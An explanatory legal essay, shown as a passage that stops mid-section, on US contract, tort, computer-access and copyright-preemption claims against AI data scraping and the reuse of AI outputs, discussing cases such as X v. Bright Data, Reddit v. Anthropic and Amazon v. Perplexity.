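# Terms-of-service claims against AI scraping and the reuse of AI outputs

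## The claims available when terms of service are broken

Terms of service are the standard contracts that websites and online services offer their users. Many forbid scraping, the automated extraction of data from a website into a form suited to storage and analysis. AI developers need enormous amounts of text to train their models, and much of it is on websites whose terms forbid scraping. Developers also write their own terms, which commonly forbid customers to use their systems' outputs to build competing models. When someone breaks such terms, the injured company can sue for breach of contract, for a tort (a civil wrong that needs no prior agreement) or under a federal statute. In the United States, much then depends on whether federal copyright law leaves states free to enforce the term.

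### The two disputes

In the more familiar type of dispute, a website sues a company that takes its pages to train an AI model or to supply a running model with fresh material. Reddit, a network of discussion forums, brought such a case in June 2025 against Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* (Rijo, 2026) lists five claims, all under state law: breach of contract, trespass to chattels, unfair competition, unjust enrichment and tortious interference with Reddit's contracts. Defendants can also include firms that scrape data and sell it. Reddit has sued one such firm, SerpApi, accusing it of scraping Reddit's content for sale to the AI company Perplexity, according to Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal*.

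These disputes are often partly about price. X Corp., which owns the platform formerly called Twitter, forbids scraping and sells access to the same posts through a tiered subscription. Judge William Alsup emphasized this in *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd*, a May 2024 ruling in the Northern District of California on X's suit against a data-scraping company.

The AI developer is the plaintiff in the other dispute. Its terms contain an output-use restriction, a clause limiting what customers may do with what the model produces, and a customer or rival ignores it. Developers typically worry about distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, which can pass on some of a model's abilities without the cost of developing them from scratch. The customer has normally opened an account and accepted the terms, so a contract is easier to prove than it is against an anonymous bot. Ownership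 of the output is less clear, because American copyright law protects human authorship and a model's output may have none. Like Reddit, the AI developer wants to control the reuse of material that it has given out and may not own.

### Breach of contract

To win a contract claim in California, a plaintiff must show four things: a contract existed, the plaintiff performed its side or had an excuse for not doing so, the defendant broke the contract, and damage resulted. The state's Supreme Court listed these elements in *Oasis West Realty v. Goldman* (2011), and courts still recite them. The Ninth Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court for the western states, did so in an otherwise unrelated appeal.

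Scrapers tend to dispute that a contract exists. Someone who ticks a box or registers an account expressly accepts the terms, which lawyers call clickwrap. Under browsewrap, the site's owner treats mere use of the site as acceptance, and a scraper can reply that it never agreed to anything. The plaintiff's own performance is easier to prove. Under California's model jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 303. Breach of Contract* (2025), the plaintiff need only show that it did "all, or substantially all, of the significant things" the contract required, and a platform that served its pages has a decent argument that it did. To decide whether the terms were breached, the court compares the defendant's conduct with their wording. A scraper would struggle to argue that its conduct fell outside X's ban on scraping "in any form, for any purpose", but would have more room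 to argue this about a ban on "commercial use".

Damage is hard to prove because the loss has to come from the particular breach the plaintiff alleges. If the plaintiff complains that a bot entered a site by a forbidden route, the loss has to come from that entry, and a drop in data sales does not obviously count.

Nothing on the list requires the plaintiff to own the data, or the data to be secret, so a contract claim is attractive to a company whose property rights are weak. Its main limit is privity, the rule that a contract binds only its parties. A firm that buys a dataset from somebody else's scraper may not be bound by the website's terms.

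### Claims that need no contract with the defendant

Torts can reach a stranger to the contract, though each protects something narrower than "our data".

Trespass to chattels protects the possession of movable property, here servers, against intentional interference that causes harm. Unjust enrichment protects a party when someone else gains a benefit at that party's expense and keeping it would be unfair. Misappropriation protects the time and money a business spends gathering or making something valuable, against a rival who takes it at little or no cost. Tortious interference protects a company's contracts with third parties against an outsider who knows of them and deliberately induces a breach or disruption, for example by selling scraping tools to account holders who have agreed not to scrape. Unfair competition, which is a statutory claim in California (section 17200 of the Business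 and Professions Code), protects competitors and the public against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business acts. To succeed under the "unlawful" branch, the plaintiff must establish a violation of another law.

Two federal statutes also come up in scraping cases. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act penalises unauthorised access to computers, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits bypassing technical barriers that control access to copyrighted works.

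### Copyright and its gaps

Reddit did not sue Anthropic for copyright infringement, although that looks like the natural claim against someone who copies a website wholesale. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court*, the intellectual property attorney Vivek Jayaram said that copyright claims are "harder to prove" and that state law gives the company more options. The reasons lie in what copyright covers, what copying it excuses and who holds it.

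Copyright covers "original works of authorship fixed in any tangible medium of expression", according to section 102(a) of the Copyright Act (reprinted in Open Casebook's *Copyright*). Section 106 gives the owner exclusive rights, including the rights to reproduce the work, adapt it, distribute copies and display it publicly. A forum post of a few paragraphs will usually qualify, but a like count or user name will not. Facts are not protected because copyright requires originality, and the person who first reports a fact has found it rather than created it. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), a case about copied telephone listings, the Supreme Court held that the labour of collecting facts does not make them protectable, although an original selection or arrangement of them can be protected.

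A single page can contain both text that copyright protects and text that anyone may copy. Ross Intelligence, a legal research startup, trained a search tool with the help of headnotes from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. Headnotes are short editorial summaries of the points in a court opinion. Anyone may copy the opinions, but the Third Circuit (the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware) held in September 2026 that copyright protects the headnotes, because writing them took enough choice to show a "creative spark" (quoted in TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial*, 2026). Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the judges got merger wrong. Under that doctrine, when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways, copyright protects neither the idea nor the wording.

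Fair use (17 U.S.C. §107) lets people use a copyrighted work without permission or payment in some circumstances. Courts decide whether a use qualifies by weighing four factors: the purpose and character of the use (including whether it is commercial), the nature of the work, how much the user took, and the effect on the market for the work.

Whether training an AI model counts as fair use was still an open question in early November 2026, according to Williams's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). In June 2025 Judge Alsup, who had decided the X case a year earlier, held in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training on books was fair use but building a library of pirated copies was not, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) describes. The same month another California judge ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, but PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) stresses that the record contained no evidence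 of market harm. The Third Circuit ruled against Ross, calling its use "minimally transformative at best" because the headnotes went into a product meant to compete with Westlaw. That was the first American appellate ruling on AI training and fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. The judges said they were not deciding a generative AI case, and Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* expects other litigants to test that limit soon.

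This uncertainty gives a website a reason to plead a claim other than copyright infringement. Fair use is a defence to copyright infringement, as Rijo points out, and a defendant cannot simply raise it against a breach of contract claim.

The most awkward problem for a platform is that it may own very little of what it displays. Under X's terms, users keep ownership of what they post ("you own your Content") and give X only a non-exclusive licence, which lets X use the content but not stop others from using it. The Ninth Circuit explained in *Minden Pictures v. John Wiley & Sons* (2015) that a non-exclusive copyright licensee has rights only against the person who granted the licence. So if a scraper copies a photograph from X, the photographer may have an infringement claim, but X does not.

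Judge Alsup of the Northern District of California said that a platform that rewrote its terms to take ownership of users' posts would endanger its safe harbours, the federal rules that shield it from liability for those posts. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects companies that publish information "provided by another", and Section 512 of the DMCA protects those that act as conduits for other people's material. A platform that owned the posts would have trouble showing that they fit either description.

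### Preemption

State contract and tort law might fill these gaps, unless federal law preempts it. Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law under the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, and it can be express or implied.

Section 301 of the Copyright Act expressly preempts certain state-law claims. Before the 1976 Act, state common law protected unpublished works and a federal statute protected published ones. Congress replaced this dual system with a single federal one, and section 301 prevents the states from creating a second. It preempts a state-law claim when the material comes within the subject matter of copyright and the state-law right is equivalent to one of copyright's exclusive rights. To decide whether the rights are equivalent, the law firm Skadden explains, courts have typically looked for an "extra element", something the state-law claim requires beyond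 copying that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim. A duty of confidence is a standard example. An additional requirement is not enough if the underlying wrong is still the copying.

Conflict preemption displaces state law that obstructs the purposes of a federal statute, even without an express preemption clause. The court has to work out those purposes from the statute as a whole, and the Supreme Court conceded in *Goldstein v. California* (1973) that "no simple formula" settles the matter. Under section 301, a judge asks whether two legal rights match, whereas under conflict preemption the judge asks how enforcing the state-law right would affect the federal scheme. A state-law right that matches nothing in the Copyright Act can therefore still be preempted if it obstructs the Act's purposes.

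### Access and copying

Most of the rulings depend on whether a claim, whatever its legal basis, is about access or copying. In an access-based claim, the plaintiff alleges that the defendant wrongly used its computer systems. In a copying-based claim, the plaintiff alleges that the defendant wrongly copied, used or sold the data it obtained there. One bot visit can support both, but the plaintiff's interest in each is different. The company owns its servers, while the posts on them may belong to millions of other people.

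In the X case, the Northern District of California distinguished claims about access from claims about copying. It treated trespass to chattels and the fraud branch of unfair competition as access claims, and misappropriation and unjust enrichment as copying claims. Breach of contract and tortious interference concerned both, because X's terms restricted how people entered the site and what they did with its contents. The judge therefore divided each of those two claims into an access part and a copying part and tested the parts separately.

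Access-based claims are less likely to be preempted by copyright law, but they require harm from the access itself, and a careful scraper may not impair the servers at all. Copying-based claims address the plaintiff's main commercial grievance, which is usually lost licensing revenue, but they carry the greatest risk of preemption.

The name of a claim does not determine how it is sorted, either. A different judge of the same court read the unjust enrichment claim in Reddit's suit against Anthropic as one about bypassed safeguards and broken access restrictions, according to Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not* (2026). How the plaintiff's lawyers describe the facts therefore matters a good deal.

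### What an early ruling decides

Few of these disputes have reached a trial, and headlines about who "won" often concern a preliminary step.

On a motion to dismiss, a federal judge takes the complaint's well-pleaded facts as true and decides whether they add up to a plausible claim. A plaintiff who survives the motion can go on to seek evidence. One who loses may be allowed to amend the complaint. X had four weeks to propose an amended one, and a later ruling in the case, published by Justia, confirms that the judge had not considered amendment futile. A California judge also dismissed Google's complaint that SerpApi had bypassed its technical safeguards, though the dismissal was provisional, as Law360's *Google's Copyright Claims Over Scraping Tossed, For Now* notes. In California's state courts, the equivalent motion is a demurrer, in which the defendant argues that a claim is legally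 insufficient even if its facts are true.

A remand is a federal judge's order sending a case back to state court, and it settles only where the case will go forward. A defendant sued in state court can move the case to federal court if it belongs there. Anthropic moved Reddit's case in July 2025, arguing that it was really about copyright, and Judge Trina Thompson sent it back in March 2026. Her order includes findings about the dispute itself, including that Anthropic was "contractually bound" by Reddit's user agreement, but as Rijo notes, those findings rest on the allegations in Reddit's complaint, which Anthropic had not yet had to answer on the merits.

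Summary judgment comes later, after the parties have exchanged evidence, and carries more weight. The judge decides a claim or an issue without a trial because the evidence leaves no genuine dispute about the facts that matter. The judgment can still be partial, as it was in the Ross litigation, where Thomson Reuters claimed infringement of 21,787 headnotes. According to the ABA Journal, the trial judge found infringement of 2,243 and left the rest for trial. The Third Circuit affirmed that partial judgment in September 2026.

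## Claims over access to servers

Walking onto someone's land without permission is trespass even if it does no damage. Servers are movable property, so their owner must also show harm. A scraper that ignores a site's terms of service may have broken a contract, but it has not trespassed on the servers if they ran exactly as before. Trespass cases about scraping therefore tend to depend on what counts as harm to a server, whereas cases under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act depend on what counts as permission.

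### The harm requirement

An early ruling, *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), strongly favored the website. Bidder's Edge ran a site where shoppers could compare listings from many online auctions. To keep the listings current, its software queried eBay about 100,000 times a day, which was between 1% and 2% of eBay's traffic. Judge Ronald Whyte of the Northern District of California granted eBay a preliminary injunction, an order that restrains a defendant while the case goes on. He reasoned that Bidder's Edge was using capacity that eBay had a right to keep for itself, and that if he let it continue, other companies would send their own robots until eBay's site slowed down. Because every visit to a website uses some capacity, the first argument would make every unwanted visit a trespass.

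The Supreme Court of California rejected that idea three years later in *Intel v. Hamidi*. Ken Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, had emailed thousands of Intel employees to criticise the company, and continued after Intel told him to stop. The emails did not damage or slow Intel's computers. Intel complained about the time its employees lost reading them and its technical staff spent trying to block them. The court ruled for Hamidi. The majority said that Judge Whyte's remark about capacity would misstate the law if it stood alone, and read his decision as resting on the threat that imitators would impair eBay's system.

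The Northern District of California quoted the *Intel* test in both of its trespass rulings in *X Corp. v. Bright Data*. Without physical damage or dispossession, the owner must show that the property was "impaired as to its condition, quality, or value", or that the owner lost the use of it "for a substantial time". Harm to the owner's business, such as damage to its reputation, is not enough if the machine itself is unaffected.

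In *Intel*, the court also held that a company can't count the cost of keeping an intruder out as its injury. It said injury has to come from "the completed tort's consequences", because otherwise "we can create injury for every supposed tort". Without this rule, a company could pay an engineer to block a harmless visitor and then sue the visitor for the engineer's salary. The rule matters a good deal to websites, which spend money on detection software and staff to run it.

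The owner can act without going to court, because the law allows "reasonable force to protect his possession against even harmless interference". A website's owner may therefore lawfully block a robot even when a suit against the robot's operator would fail, for example by limiting how many pages a visitor can load or by using puzzles meant to tell people from robots.

### X Corp. v. Bright Data

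Bright Data, an Israeli company, sells datasets it has scraped, scraping tools, and access to a proxy network. A proxy is an intermediary computer that relays requests so that they appear to come from its own IP address, the number that identifies a machine on the internet. A scraper that spreads its requests across many proxies can avoid a site's limit on pages per address, because its traffic appears to come from many light users.

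X sued in July 2023 and added a trespass claim that November. It alleged that Bright Data was using its servers without permission, evading its technical defences and helping customers do the same. At this stage X did not suggest that Bright Data had taken anything a visitor needed an account to see.

In May 2024 the Northern District of California dismissed the trespass claim because X had alleged harm without describing it. X repeated the words of the legal test in its complaint and added little except that Bright Data had "diminished the server capacity that X Corp. can devote to its legitimate users". Judge Alsup would not assume that a scraper burdens a server more than a person with a browser does, and it may well burden it less. He cited an article by Andrew Sellars, who points out that a browser might load dozens of resources to display a page, while a scraper needs only one of them.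 At the hearing, one of X's lawyers conceded that "we don't know exactly how much intrusion there has been".

That left only the fact that Bright Data had sent requests in breach of X's terms, which, the judge wrote, "does not itself impair the servers". He accepted that a denial-of-service attack, which floods a site with requests and often forces it offline, could qualify as trespass, but X had shown nothing of the kind. Without harm to the servers, the parts of X's contract and interference claims that concerned access also failed, because both claims require damage.

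X filed a new, much more detailed complaint, and in November 2024 the Northern District of California let the trespass claim proceed. X alleged that scrapers made up only 3 to 5% of its total traffic, which would have been weak support for the claim on its own, but that they accounted for 10 to 20% of traffic at some moments and 99% of requests at some locations on the site.

X said this bunching does damage because it assigns particular kinds of request to particular servers, which must handle them even when other servers are idle. Scrapers also request a lot of material that ordinary users rarely look at, so X has to fetch it from more expensive storage instead of its cache, which is quick and cheap to retrieve from. According to the complaint, individual servers sometimes failed, human users had a "glitchy, lagged user experience", and X had to buy 10 to 20% more server capacity than it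 otherwise needed, at a cost of over $100 million a year.

In May X had only asserted that its servers were harmed, and a judge need not accept a bare conclusion even on a motion to dismiss. X now alleged facts from which harm followed, including a mechanism by which a small share of traffic could overload a large system.

The spending on servers also counted as harm under *Intel*. Paying a team to keep scrapers out is a cost of preventing a trespass, but if X buys more servers because scrapers have used up the capacity of its existing ones, the purchase is a consequence of the trespass. Judge Alsup called the new spending "a one-to-one measure of the old property's substantially impaired use".

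Bright Data objected that X had not lost the use of any property, because X had bought more servers and those servers worked. The judge replied that X was complaining about its original servers, which could not cope without the new ones, and that some failures continued even with the new ones in place.

Bright Data also cited *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2020), in which another judge of the same court rejected a trespass claim against a spyware company that sent its messages through WhatsApp's servers. Those messages imitated ordinary traffic and did not impair the servers, and Bright Data said the same was true of scrapers. Judge Alsup accepted that scrapers might enter the system looking like ordinary users, but thought their later activity differed enough from ordinary use to strain the system at scale.

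Third, Bright Data argued that individuals account for 99% of requests for Elon Musk's posts and scrapers for 99% of requests for his public profile information, and that X had designed its system to serve both. The judge answered that without scrapers, X would plausibly have used much of its property differently.

These answers were enough at the motion-to-dismiss stage, but X would have had a harder time at trial. Its figures describe scrapers in general. Bright Data did not contest at that stage that a valid claim against scrapers would also be valid against Bright Data, so X did not have to show how much of the traffic was Bright Data's. At trial, X would have had to show this and to separate the capacity it bought because of scrapers from the spare capacity that any large platform buys for busy periods.

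X had to show that the access was unauthorised as well as harmful, and its terms of service helped to show that it was unauthorised. Bright Data said that it had viewed public pages as any user might, and compared itself to search crawlers like Google's. But X allowed Google to crawl certain posts, whereas it alleged that it had refused Bright Data permission, both in its terms and by blocking accounts linked to the company, and that Bright Data had immediately returned. Terms of service can therefore establish the lack of consent needed for a trespass claim, but the plaintiff must prove harm by other means.

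X's claim that Bright Data had engaged in fraudulent business practices also survived because of the alleged evasion. In May the judge had seen no deception, because nobody has a duty to identify themselves by a particular IP address and Bright Data had no need to log in. He had described a stronger case, in which a platform bans a company's account and the company returns under a different one. X's new complaint came close to that, alleging that most of X's content had been visible only to registered users since July 2023, so anyone scraping on Bright Data's scale needed "legions of fake accounts".

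The judge also let the access parts of the contract and interference claims go ahead, now that X had described some damage, but again held that copyright law preempted the claims based on copying.

The case stopped before X had to prove its figures at trial. Bright Data had filed antitrust counterclaims accusing X of monopolising a market in "public-square data", and the Northern District of California let most of them proceed in April 2025. In June the companies told the court they had reached a settlement in principle, according to MLex's *X Corp. nears settlement with Bright Data in US case over data-scraping* (2025), and the judge put the case on hold. The stay is the last event in Law360's record of the case.

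### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) summarizes the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act as forbidding anyone to obtain information by intentionally accessing a protected computer "without authorization or in excess of authorized access". A website that sues under the Act must usually show losses of at least $5,000 within a year, but it does not need to show that its servers slowed down. The losses can include the cost of responding to the intrusion, which would not count under *Intel*.

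The hard question is who decides what is authorised. The Act creates criminal as well as civil liability, so if a site's terms determined what was authorised, millions of people who ignore those terms could be committing federal crimes.

The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had used his valid login to look up a licence plate in a police database for money. His department's rules forbade this, but the Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was allowed into that database and his reasons for using it did not matter. The majority described the test as "gates-up-or-down", meaning that a person either may enter a given part of a computer or may not. In a footnote, it left open whether only a technical barrier can close the gate or whether a contract can too.

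In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit applied this idea to scraping. hiQ scraped public LinkedIn profiles and sold employers predictions about which of their staff might leave. LinkedIn sent a letter demanding that it stop. hiQ asked for an injunction to keep its access, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the injunction. The judges said that public parts of a website "are open to anyone with a web browser", a passage that the Northern District of California later quoted against X. Because these pages have no gate, nobody needs authorisation to view them, so there was no authorisation for LinkedIn's letter to revoke.

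The judges also worried that letting platforms decide who may collect public data that the platforms do not own could create "information monopolies". But in this preliminary ruling they decided only that hiQ had raised serious questions about whether the Act applied, and they noted that a website might still sue for trespass if scraping caused demonstrable harm.

The Ninth Circuit treated pages behind a login differently in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Facebook users had given Power their login details so that it could gather their social media data in one place. Facebook told Power to stop, but Power continued. According to Jones Day, the court held that a platform can revoke a third party's access even where users have shared their credentials, and that continuing after a cease-and-desist letter violates the Act. The two decisions are consistent if a site can withdraw permission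 only where visitors needed it in the first place.

California has a similar statute, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, and scraping claims under it can also fail early. In September 2025 a federal judge dismissed such a claim by the celebrity-biography site Famous Birthdays against an influencer-marketing website, but allowed its copyright claims to continue. The parties ended the case in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Famous Birthdays Website Drops Data-Scraping, Copyright Lawsuit* (2026).

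### AI agents and Amazon v. Perplexity

Access can still be disputed when an account holder has asked software to use the account. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet whose assistant can find products on Amazon and buy them for the user. Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and keep to the public parts of the site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Comet's assistant worked inside customers' accounts, and Amazon said it could not tell the assistant's activity from a person's. Before the launch, Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products would not have permission to use the store. Perplexity declined to add a user-agent string, a line of text that identifies software to a website, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026).

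Amazon sued in November 2025 under the federal and California Acts. As in *Power Ventures*, the site was password-protected, the users were willing, and the defendant had been told to stay out. On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney found that Amazon was likely to win and granted a preliminary injunction.

The Ninth Circuit vacated it on August 4. It was the first federal appeals court to consider how the Act applies to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The judges did not decide whether Amazon had withdrawn permission, because they concluded that Perplexity had not accessed Amazon's computers at all. They reasoned that the Act punishes "whoever" gains access, and that the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so it is the customer who gains access, through his or her own computer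 (McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026).

The judges supported this reading with the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. They feared that under Amazon's theory, ordinary people could face criminal liability for using an agent. The California claim failed for the same reason, although that statute also covers people who cause access. The judges also thought the balance of interests favoured Perplexity. They wrote in the opinion that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

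This helps companies whose software acts for a particular user on that user's machine. It probably does much less for a developer that crawls the web for training data. The developer runs the crawler on its own computers and no customer has asked for the page, so a court could not attribute the access to anyone else.

Scraping tools like those Bright Data sells fall somewhere between the two. Eric Goldman, a law professor who added comments to McCarthy's post, compares Comet with the software in *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007). As he reads that case, RMG supplied ticket brokers with a program for grabbing scarce tickets and relayed their requests through many IP addresses to avoid blocks. Ticketmaster won against RMG on several legal theories, even though the brokers operated the software. Goldman expects courts to look closely at how much a provider helps its users. He thinks that at some point,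 which nobody can yet locate, the provider becomes the one who gains access.

The Ninth Circuit did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what the assistant does, so a trespass claim remains possible. It would be hard to win, though, because an assistant that buys one customer's groceries is unlikely to strain Amazon's servers. The judges added in a footnote that Amazon could still "regulate access to Amazon.com via private terms of service for its users".

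On August 18, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to FindLaw (2026). The court refused on September 10. On September 21, Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity, a day after it had begun blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta. People who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was violating Amazon's Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed". *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) describes both moves as relying on contract law rather than hacking law. One difficulty with this approach is that the people who accepted the conditions are Amazon's own customers, whom it has little wish to sue.

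### Which access claims survive

In the Ninth Circuit's states, a scraper that reads public pages at a modest pace faces little risk under trespass law or the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, even if the site's terms forbid scraping. A trespass claim becomes realistic once the traffic is heavy or concentrated enough to make servers fail, but the website needs detailed records to show this. The website has a much stronger claim under the Act if the scraper got past a login, particularly after the website clearly refused it access, unless the software was acting for an account holder, as Comet does.

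Websites therefore have a legal reason to put more pages behind a login, as X did in 2023, even though this makes the pages harder for everyone else to reach.

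## Claims over copying that do not rest on a contract

Companies that sue scrapers often care less about the load on their servers than about lost licensing fees. Claims for unjust enrichment, misappropriation and unfair competition seem to fit that complaint because they require neither a contract nor an overloaded machine, but American courts usually dismiss them because section 301 of the Copyright Act preempts them. Some plaintiffs have done better with section 1201 of the DMCA, the federal ban on bypassing technical barriers, although a platform suing under it still faces the problem that other people own most of the posts.

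### The two steps of section 301

A court applying section 301 first decides whether the copied material falls within the subject matter of copyright, and then whether the state-law right is equivalent to one of copyright's exclusive rights.

Defendants rarely have trouble showing that the copied material falls within copyright's subject matter. The category of "literary works" alone covers nearly anything written in words or numbers, including news articles and forum posts. The legislative history weighs against an argument a website might make, that state law should be free to protect the facts on its pages because copyright does not. According to the history quoted in the Department of Justice's *1844. Copyright Law -- Preemption Of State Law*, once a work fits a general category of copyright, "the bill prevents the states from protecting it", even if the work is too minimal to earn federal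 protection.

Congress left facts and ideas unprotected so that anyone could build on them, and a state that banned copying them would undo that choice. If a telephone company could use state law to stop a rival from copying its listings, *Feist* would have changed very little. A website whose pages hold mostly facts can therefore have neither a copyright claim nor a state-law claim over the copying.

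The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, took this view in *NBA v. Motorola* (1997). Motorola sold a pager that showed scores and statistics from basketball games in progress. Copyright covers the broadcast of a game but not the game itself. The trial judge thought state law could protect the game even though it could not protect the broadcast. The Second Circuit disagreed, holding that section 301 bars misappropriation claims over the unprotected elements of a work as well as the protected ones.

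Most of the argument is therefore about whether the state claim is equivalent to a copyright claim or has an extra element. Suppose a state let websites sue anyone who knowingly copied their reviews for profit. Unlike a copyright owner, the website would have to prove knowledge and profit, but those requirements would only narrow the cases in which copying is wrongful. The wrong would still be the copying, and the Second Circuit held in *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992) that requirements such as knowledge or intent do not save a claim from preemption. By contrast, an employer whose employee leaked unpublished reviews could sue over the breach of confidence.

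Soocher (2021) reports in *How NY Courts Find Copyright Preemption of State Law Claims* that New York courts typically find that breach of contract has the extra element a state claim needs to avoid copyright preemption, but disagree about conversion, the tort of treating someone else's property as one's own. There is a separate dispute about whether contract claims should be treated this way.

### Unjust enrichment and the Ziff Davis ruling

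An unjust enrichment claim over copied articles is much the same complaint that a copyright owner would make.

In 2025, Ziff Davis sued OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, bringing nine claims that included copyright infringement and unjust enrichment. Ziff Davis has more than 45 publications and internet brands, including CNET and Mashable. It produces nearly 2 million articles a year and puts few of them behind a paywall. According to its complaint, OpenAI trained models on those articles, taking some from existing collections of scraped pages and gathering others with its own crawler, GPTBot.

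Judge Sidney Stein of the Southern District of New York dismissed Ziff Davis's unjust enrichment claim against OpenAI on December 15, 2025. Ziff Davis did not dispute that its articles were within the subject matter of copyright. It argued that its claim concerned OpenAI's use of the articles to develop new technology, which it said was different from reproducing them.

This argument has some force. Section 106 contains no general right to control the use of a work, so someone can learn to cook from a recipe book and open a restaurant without infringing copyright. But Ziff Davis wanted payment for OpenAI's unauthorized use of its works, which is what a copyright owner normally wants from an infringer. Stein explained in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025) that the claim had the same "fundamental nature" as a claim to enforce copyright. He cited two California rulings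 from 2024, *Doe 1 v. GitHub* and *Anderson v. Stability AI*, in which judges had dismissed similar claims about training generative AI.

Ziff Davis lost fairly little in the ruling. OpenAI had not asked the judge to dismiss the claims of direct copyright infringement through training and model outputs. The judge also allowed claims that OpenAI had contributed to infringement by its users and had stripped identifying information, such as notices of ownership, from the articles, as well as part of a trademark claim. A publisher that owns its articles can still bring claims like these. A platform with only a non-exclusive licence to its users' posts usually cannot, so preemption most hurts the companies that turned to state law because they had no copyright to enforce.

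### Misappropriation and hot news

Misappropriation looks like the better claim for someone who has collected material without owning it. It goes back to *International News Service v. Associated Press* (1918). International News Service took war news from the Associated Press's bulletin boards and early editions and sold it to competing newspapers. The Supreme Court held that a news agency could stop a competitor from doing this even though nobody owns the news.

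Little of that protection survived the 1976 Copyright Act. If a plaintiff complains only that someone copied material it spent money to produce, the claim fails, as an unjust enrichment claim does. But the congressional report on the Act said that states could still protect a publisher against a competitor who systematically took its "hot" news, and in *NBA v. Motorola* the Second Circuit set out what such a claim requires.

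The plaintiff must show that it gathered time-sensitive information at some cost and that the defendant is free-riding on that effort in direct competition with it. Such free-riding must also reduce the incentive to gather the information so much that it would substantially threaten the existence or quality of the plaintiff's product. A copyright owner does not have to prove any of this, and the requirements of time-sensitivity, free-riding and a threat to the product distinguish the claim from one about copying.

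The NBA still lost because Motorola and its partner in the pager business were not free-riding on any information service of the NBA's. The partner paid its own reporters to follow the broadcasts and enter the statistics. The Second Circuit also ruled against the banks in *Barclays v. Theflyonthewall.com* (2011), where a website had published their stock recommendations before they wanted the market to have them. The court held that the website was reporting news that the banks themselves had made, and that section 301 preempted their claim.

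A claim about AI training would be even harder, because training data is seldom recent. Reddit's archive, for example, is valuable to developers partly because it holds nearly two decades of conversation. A news agency might have a better case against an AI service that uses the agency's reports from that morning to answer questions about the news, if the agency could show that people used the AI service instead of its own and that the loss threatened its reporting.

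Outside New York, a misappropriation claim can also fail under conflict preemption, as X's claim against Bright Data did in the Northern District of California. Skadden describes that approach as arguably a significant departure from many years of rulings about the extra element.

### Unfair competition

Unfair competition includes wrongs that have nothing to do with copying, such as tricking customers into thinking one company's goods are another's. Copyright law does not deal with that kind of deception. Similarly, X's claim about fraudulent business practices survived because of the alleged fake accounts. An unfair competition claim runs into difficulty when the plaintiff's real complaint is that a competitor took its content.

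Reddit tried to get around this in a second lawsuit, filed in New York in October 2025 against Perplexity, SerpApi and two other data companies. It alleged that the defendants had taken its material from Google's search results instead of from Reddit. Google uses a system called SearchGuard to keep automated visitors off its results pages. Reddit alleged that SerpApi sold a tool for getting past SearchGuard, and that Perplexity used it to collect excerpts of Reddit posts for its answers. In its complaint, Reddit (2025) said that Perplexity's citations to Reddit had increased forty-fold after Reddit told it to stop.

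Judge Paul Engelmayer of the Southern District of New York dismissed the unfair competition and unjust enrichment claims on July 31, 2026. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), he found both claims were essentially about unauthorised reproduction, and that getting past SearchGuard did not add an element different in kind.

Judge Thompson might have disagreed that bypassing the safeguards was a means of copying. In her remand order in the Anthropic case four months earlier, she had seen the safeguard as a separate interest. Crowell & Moring report that she treated bypassed safeguards as part of what made Reddit's claims different from copyright claims.

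Judge Engelmayer did let a state-law claim for civil conspiracy proceed, reasoning that it depended on a DMCA violation and that the defendants' agreement to get around SearchGuard was an extra element. In his view, though, the bypass added nothing to the unfair competition claim. The two conclusions can be reconciled if what matters is the underlying wrong, which was the taking of content in the unfair competition claim and the violation of a federal statute in the conspiracy claim.

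### What section 1201 requires

Section 301 preempts only rights under state law, so it cannot preempt a claim under section 1201, which Congress added to federal copyright law in 1998.

Duke Law School's *Casebook Chapter Fifteen* explains how Section 1201 works. Section 1201(a)(1)(A) makes it illegal to circumvent a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Section 1201(a)(2) forbids trafficking in tools for doing so. Section 1201(b)(1) covers tools that defeat protections limiting what people can do with a work once they have it. An example of such a protection is software that lets someone watch a film but not copy it.

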